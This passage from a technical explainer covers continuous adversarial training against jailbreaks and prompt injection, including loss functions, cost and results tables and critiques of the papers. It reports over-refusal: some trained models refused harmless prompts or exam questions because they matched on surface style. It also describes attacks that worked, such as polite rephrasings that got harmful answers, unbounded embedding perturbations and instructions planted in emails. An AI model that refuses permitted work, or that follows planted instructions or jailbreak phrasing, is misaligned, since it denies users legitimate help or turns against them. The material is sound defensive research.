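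$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid X+\delta^*)+\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta^*)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid X)\big]$$

The first term (the "toward" loss) rewards the refusal, and the second (the "away" loss) penalises the harmful answer. Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.5 on the perturbed prompt. The two terms add up to $0.805-0.347=0.458$. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.01, the sum falls to −2.05.

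A model could minimise both terms by refusing everything. The third term, the utility loss, prevents this by training the model to give good answers to ordinary, unperturbed prompts, with seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. The utility loss has the same role as the labelled loss in virtual adversarial training, which stops the model from ignoring its input.

The away loss has no lower limit because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. In early experiments it dominated training, and models with very large away losses stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs below which further reductions in either loss barely affect the training objective.

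### CAPO: a version without ordinary examples

The same paper proposes a second method, CAPO, based on preference training. Preference training shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and trains it to favour the better one. CAPO compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original, $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid X+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid X)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid X)},\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

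(The paper prints a minus sign in front of the expectation, which would push $h$ away from its target.)

With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. If the original model assigns equal probability to the refusal and the harmful answer on the clean prompt, the trained model should make the refusal $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as the harmful answer under attack. The loss rises again if $h$ goes above 2. This keeps the trained model close to the original, so CAPO needs no ordinary examples.

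The frozen copy sees only the clean prompt. When Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed its input as well, training became unstable.

### What it costs

R2D2 was the first adversarial training method to make chat models noticeably harder to jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues published it in 2024 with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. R2D2 has nearly the same objective as CAT but searches for altered text. The table compares how much computation the three methods need.

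| | R2D2 (text) | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the model per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Examples per weight update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

At these speeds, R2D2 would take about 871 hours on one graphics processor, and CAT would take about 42 minutes. Part of the gap is because R2D2 trains for more updates on larger batches. Per training example, the continuous methods are about 120 times as fast as R2D2.

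One gradient step may be enough. On Gemma-2B, CAPO lowered the success rate of GCG, a widely used automatic attack, by 62.5 percentage points with one step and 52.5 points with ten. The one-step model lost slightly more accuracy than the ten-step model on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Results from 2024

Xhonneux and colleagues used LoRA to train five open chat models with 2 to 7 billion weights, which are small and old by 2026 standards. They then tested the models with three automatic attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each cell gives the attacks' success rates in that order, in percent.

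| Model | No adversarial training | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70 / 12.5 / 27.5 | 5 / 5 / 15 | 17.5 / 5 / 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 / 12.5 / 40 | 5 / 2.5 / 40 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 / 65 / 90 | 17.5 / 0 / 77.5 | not reported |
| Zephyr-7B | 75 / 60 / 87.5 | 5 / 0 / 10 | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5 / 10 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 0 | not reported |

(One table in the paper labels the trained Zephyr model "CAPO", but the text describes it as CAT.)

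Both methods greatly reduced the success of GCG and AutoDAN. PAIR, which produces more varied prompts, still succeeded against Mistral 77.5% of the time after CAT, and CAT didn't reduce PAIR's success against Phi-3 at all. R2D2, tested on a Zephyr model, stopped GCG and AutoDAN completely, but PAIR still succeeded 60% of the time according to the paper's table and 40% according to its text. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between these rates mean little.

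The training made the models somewhat less useful. On MT-Bench, which rates open-ended conversation out of 10, Zephyr's score fell from 7.28 to 5.51 and Llama-2's from 6.27 to 6.04.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma and Phi-3 with the CAPO loss but without perturbations. GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, down for Gemma and up for Phi-3, so the perturbations were essential. The researchers didn't compare them with random noise. NEFTune showed that noise alone can change how a chat model writes, so these results can't show whether the worst-case direction matters.

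### Why should it help against real prompts?

Prompts reach the model as embeddings, so a model that refused everywhere in a large region around a harmful request would also refuse every rewording in that region. But the region used in this training is small. Xhonneux and colleagues mostly set its radius between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of the embeddings. Two embeddings of average length are within a radius of 0.1 of each other only if their cosine distance is below 0.005. (The appendix gives a radius of 0.3 for two of the CAT models, which would raise this limit to 0.045.) Jailbreaks also tend to add words, which a perturbation can't do.

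The training therefore almost certainly includes no jailbreak that anyone could type. As with the classifiers, its protection has to extend beyond the perturbations it uses. The protection may extend this far because different jailbreaks and perturbations exploit the same weaknesses inside the model, so removing these weaknesses blocks both.

Xhonneux and colleagues offer some evidence for such a link. Across versions of Gemma trained with different settings, resistance to perturbations and resistance to GCG had a correlation of 0.99, with a p-value of 0.0075. But those figures are consistent with a sample of only four models, and all the versions came from the same original model.

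When the researchers removed the limit on the radius and allowed perturbations of any size, the attack broke every model, including those with adversarial training. This matters little for a model that users can reach only through text, but anyone who downloads an open model can change its embeddings directly.

### A theory from 2026

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, try to prove that training on perturbed embeddings protects against changes to the input itself. They study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their prompts contain numbers instead of words. Each prompt has $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a query $x_q$. The examples satisfy $y_i=w^\top x_i$, where $w$ is a hidden vector that differs from prompt to prompt,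 and the model has to predict $w^\top x_q$.

The model is a linear transformer with one layer. It multiplies every $x_i$ by an embedding matrix $W$ and then applies a simplified form of attention. The argument has five steps:

1. During training, an adversary shifts the embedding $Wx_i$ of each example by up to $\varepsilon$ to make the squared error as large as possible.
2. This worst-case error has no convenient formula, so Fu and Wang replace it with an upper bound and minimise that.
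3. They solve for the best attention weights. The trained model predicts

$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,x_i^\top A\,x_q,\qquad A=W^\top\big(W\Gamma\Lambda W^\top+\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2I\big)^{-1}W\Lambda$$

   where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries, and $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$ when there are many examples.

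4. At test time, the adversary no longer touches the embeddings. It shifts the last $M$ inputs $x_i$ by up to $\rho$ each, as a stand-in for a jailbreak.
5. Fu and Wang prove that the average worst-case error is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger training radius $\varepsilon$ shrinks the first term. Fu and Wang conclude that this is why perturbing embeddings protects against jailbreaks.

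To see what the training does, suppose the inputs are single numbers with a variance of 1, $W$ is 1, and there are very many examples. Then $A=1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon=0$, $A$ is 1 and the clean predictions are correct. With $\varepsilon=1$, $A$ is 0.5, which halves the effect of a shift in the inputs but also makes every clean prediction half as large as it should be. As the radius $\varepsilon$ grows, the model moves towards predicting 0 for every prompt.

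The bound is consistent with both this outcome and useful robustness. In the proof, the constant $\mathcal{O}(1)$ is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, the variance of the correct answers. The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer, so a model that always predicts 0 has an average error of $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, and no attack can change that error. The bound is always at least twice this model's error. The result shows that a larger radius limits how much an attack can disturb the prediction, but not that the model stays accurate.

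The proof also treats a term that contains $W$ as a constant, although the model is supposed to learn $W$. If $W$ can grow from 1 to 10 in the example above, $A$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and the perturbation hardly matters. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent this.

Several assumptions separate the theory from real chat models:

- Real models have many layers and a nonlinear form of attention.
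- The inputs are normally distributed numbers, and the task is regression.
- The test-time attack shifts numbers by a limited amount, while a jailbreak replaces or adds whole tokens.
- The adversary tries to cause an error, not a particular harmful answer, and the objective has no refusals and no utility loss.

Fu and Wang reply that a real model also obtains its embeddings by multiplying one-hot vectors by a matrix, and that earlier experiments found that linear and ordinary attention behave similarly. Both points support the analogy, but the theorem covers only the simple model.

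### ER-CAT: evening out the embedding matrix

The bound is smaller when the largest singular values of $W$ are not too large and the smallest are not too small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value. They call the result ER-CAT and tested it on six models with six attacks, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts at each. They measured usefulness by the win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for the length of the answers. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, averaged over the six attacks, and then this win rate, both in percent.

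| Model | No adversarial training | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 / 76.9 | 7.6 / 36.7 | 10.9 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 / 91.0 | 4.9 / 15.8 | 5.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 / 86.7 | 12.4 / 67.5 | 5.7 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 / 86.0 | 2.1 / 45.7 | 2.5 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 / 91.1 | 12.5 / 77.1 | 9.0 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 / 64.0 | 6.1 / 41.8 | 6.3 / 40.4 |

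Both methods protected every model but greatly reduced usefulness. After CAT, Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, a far greater loss than its MT-Bench scores indicated. Fu and Wang report that ER-CAT gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness, which is true for four of the models. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful and only slightly easier to attack, and it made Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 harder to attack with little loss of usefulness. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma, ER-CAT was worse than CAT in both average robustness and average usefulness.

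The penalty may not have caused the improvements. ER-CAT gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, while CAT gave it 0.5, and a lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Changing $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on usefulness or robustness. Fu and Wang attribute this to the optimiser, which rescales gradients, but the penalty could also have little effect. Running ER-CAT with $\beta=0$ and the same weight of 0.1 would show whether the penalty caused the improvements.

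These experiments also don't test the theory's main prediction, because they all used a radius of 0.05. Xhonneux and colleagues did vary the radius, but their paper gives conflicting accounts of the result. The main text reports that larger radii made Gemma more robust and less useful, and the appendix describes the opposite trend.

### Mixing in real text, and weighting the hard cases

MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) trains on both perturbed embeddings and altered text, including paraphrases. The altered text covers changes that no small perturbation can produce. Training takes about as long as with CAT or CAPO.

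Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, compared the methods on 40 HarmBench requests under four conditions: the plain request, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. The average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 6.25% after CAT and 3.1% after MixAT. On Zephyr, the rates were 7.5% and 1.25%. Adding real text to the training therefore seems to help.

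Their own method, WARDEN, leaves the perturbations alone and changes how training combines the losses. CAT averages the adversarial loss over all the examples, so a few dangerous failures can disappear among many easy successes. WARDEN minimises the average under the worst reweighting $Q$ of the training examples that stays close to the equal weighting $P$. An $f$-divergence, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, limits the distance between them. With the KL divergence, which the experiments use, the objective is

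$$\min_\theta\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\eta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\}=\min_{\theta,\;\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\eta+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\}$$

where $\ell$ is the adversarial loss of one example, $\eta$ is the largest divergence allowed, and $\kappa$ sets an extra penalty on the divergence. The right-hand side needs no search over reweightings. It gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. Suppose three examples have a loss of 0 and a fourth has a loss of 2. With $\lambda+\kappa=1$, the fourth gets 71% of the total weight. With $\lambda+\kappa=10$, it gets 29%, close to the 25% of an ordinary average. One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ along with the model, and another calculates the best $\lambda$ for every batch.

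WARDEN helped most where the original method left many weaknesses. Combined with CAPO, it lowered the average success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr. With CAT on Mistral, the rate fell from 10.0% to about 5.7%.

The smaller gains could be due to differences between training runs. On Zephyr, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time against the CAT model that Zhang and colleagues trained, but 5.0% of the time against the one that CAT's inventors released. The rates for the two versions of WARDEN were 3.9% and 6.25%, so one of them did worse than the released CAT model.

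### Prompt injection, a different danger

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) study a different danger, prompt injection. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions it finds there that its user never gave. The model should ignore these instructions and carry on with the user's task.

Their starting point is Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains on fixed texts with inserted instructions. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

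$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the text with the inserted instruction, $y_w$ is an answer to the user's request, and $y_l$ is an answer that follows the inserted instruction. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the original model without the defense, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

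DPO keeps the model close to the original model, $\pi_0$, on the attacked input, where $\pi_0$ behaves unsafely. Chen and colleagues attribute part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness to this, so their SecPO loss evaluates $\pi_0$ on the text without the inserted instruction. CAPO already does something similar by running its frozen copy of the model on the unperturbed prompt.

Their main defence combines this loss with adversarial training on real text, using the strongest inserted instructions an automatic search can find. Searching over text takes a lot of computation, which CAT and CAPO avoid. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody had previously reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection.

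Compared with Meta-SecAlign, adversarial training cut the success rates of three attacks that adjust to the model by factors of 1.5 to 14.5. Replacing DPO with the SecPO loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. On a benchmark of agent tasks, with up to 800 attempts per task, the strongest attack tested succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the full defence and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Earlier tests of Meta-SecAlign against fixed attacks had found success rates below 10%, so a low success rate for one attack is a poor predictor of how a defence will do against a stronger one.

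Success against jailbreaks, which *SecPO* leaves out of its scope, doesn't show that perturbing embeddings would also help against prompt injection. An inserted instruction may be harmless in itself, so the model can't rely on recognising harmful content. It has to track which part of the input an instruction came from, and it should answer normally rather than refuse.

### Harmful intent or a surface cue?

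A model can score well against jailbreaks by refusing anything that looks like its harmful training prompts. HarmBench requests tend to be commands that begin with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The same polite phrasing also got it to answer a harmful request. They saw this pattern in their own models too.

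They measured the problem in three ways. They wrote 40 harmless prompts in the style of HarmBench and counted how many each model answered. They counted refusals on 100 questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They also rephrased the harmful requests politely and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Training | Harmless prompts answered | Exam questions refused (of 5,700) | Polite harmful requests answered |
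|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 100% | 5 | 0% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 100% | 0 | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 97.5% | 0 | 25% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 65% | 20 | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 90% | 2 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 100% | 0 | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 100% | 20 | 15% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100% | 0 | 52.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 99% | 217 | 0% |
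| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 42.5% | 308 | 12.5% |

(A score of 99% is impossible with 40 prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured 97.5% on the released CAT version of Zephyr.)

R2D2 refused more than half of the harmless prompts, so it had learned the style of the requests. Earlier tests did not show this because they left out the markers that a chat interface puts around a user's message, and the model rarely refused without them.

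Models trained with the continuous methods relied less on style. Most of them answered nearly all the harmless prompts. In most cases they also complied with fewer polite harmful requests than before, although the training requests weren't polite, so they must have learned something about the content. However, Phi-3 refused 14 of the 40 harmless prompts after CAT. One version of WARDEN brought the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B down to 0%, but left the model answering only 65% of the harmless prompts.

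Alarming words such as "kill" or "bomb" are another possible cue. A model that refused every prompt containing them would block many harmful requests, but it would also refuse harmless questions. The 40 prompts barely test this, because only one contains such a word. It is "Tell me how to kill a linux process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Gemma after either kind of training and Mistral after CAT answered all 40 prompts, including this one. The exam may contain more such words, but the paper gives only the total number of refusals. Zhang and colleagues use the same 40 prompts, and Fu and Wang measure only win rates, so none of these tests shows how often a model refuses harmless prompts with alarming words.

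The training gives little reason to expect models to avoid this shortcut. A small perturbation probably can't turn "kill" into a harmless word, so every perturbed prompt still contains the cue and is paired with a refusal. As with word overlap in MNLI, the model needs counterexamples. These could come only from the ordinary conversations in the utility loss, but CAPO uses no such conversations.
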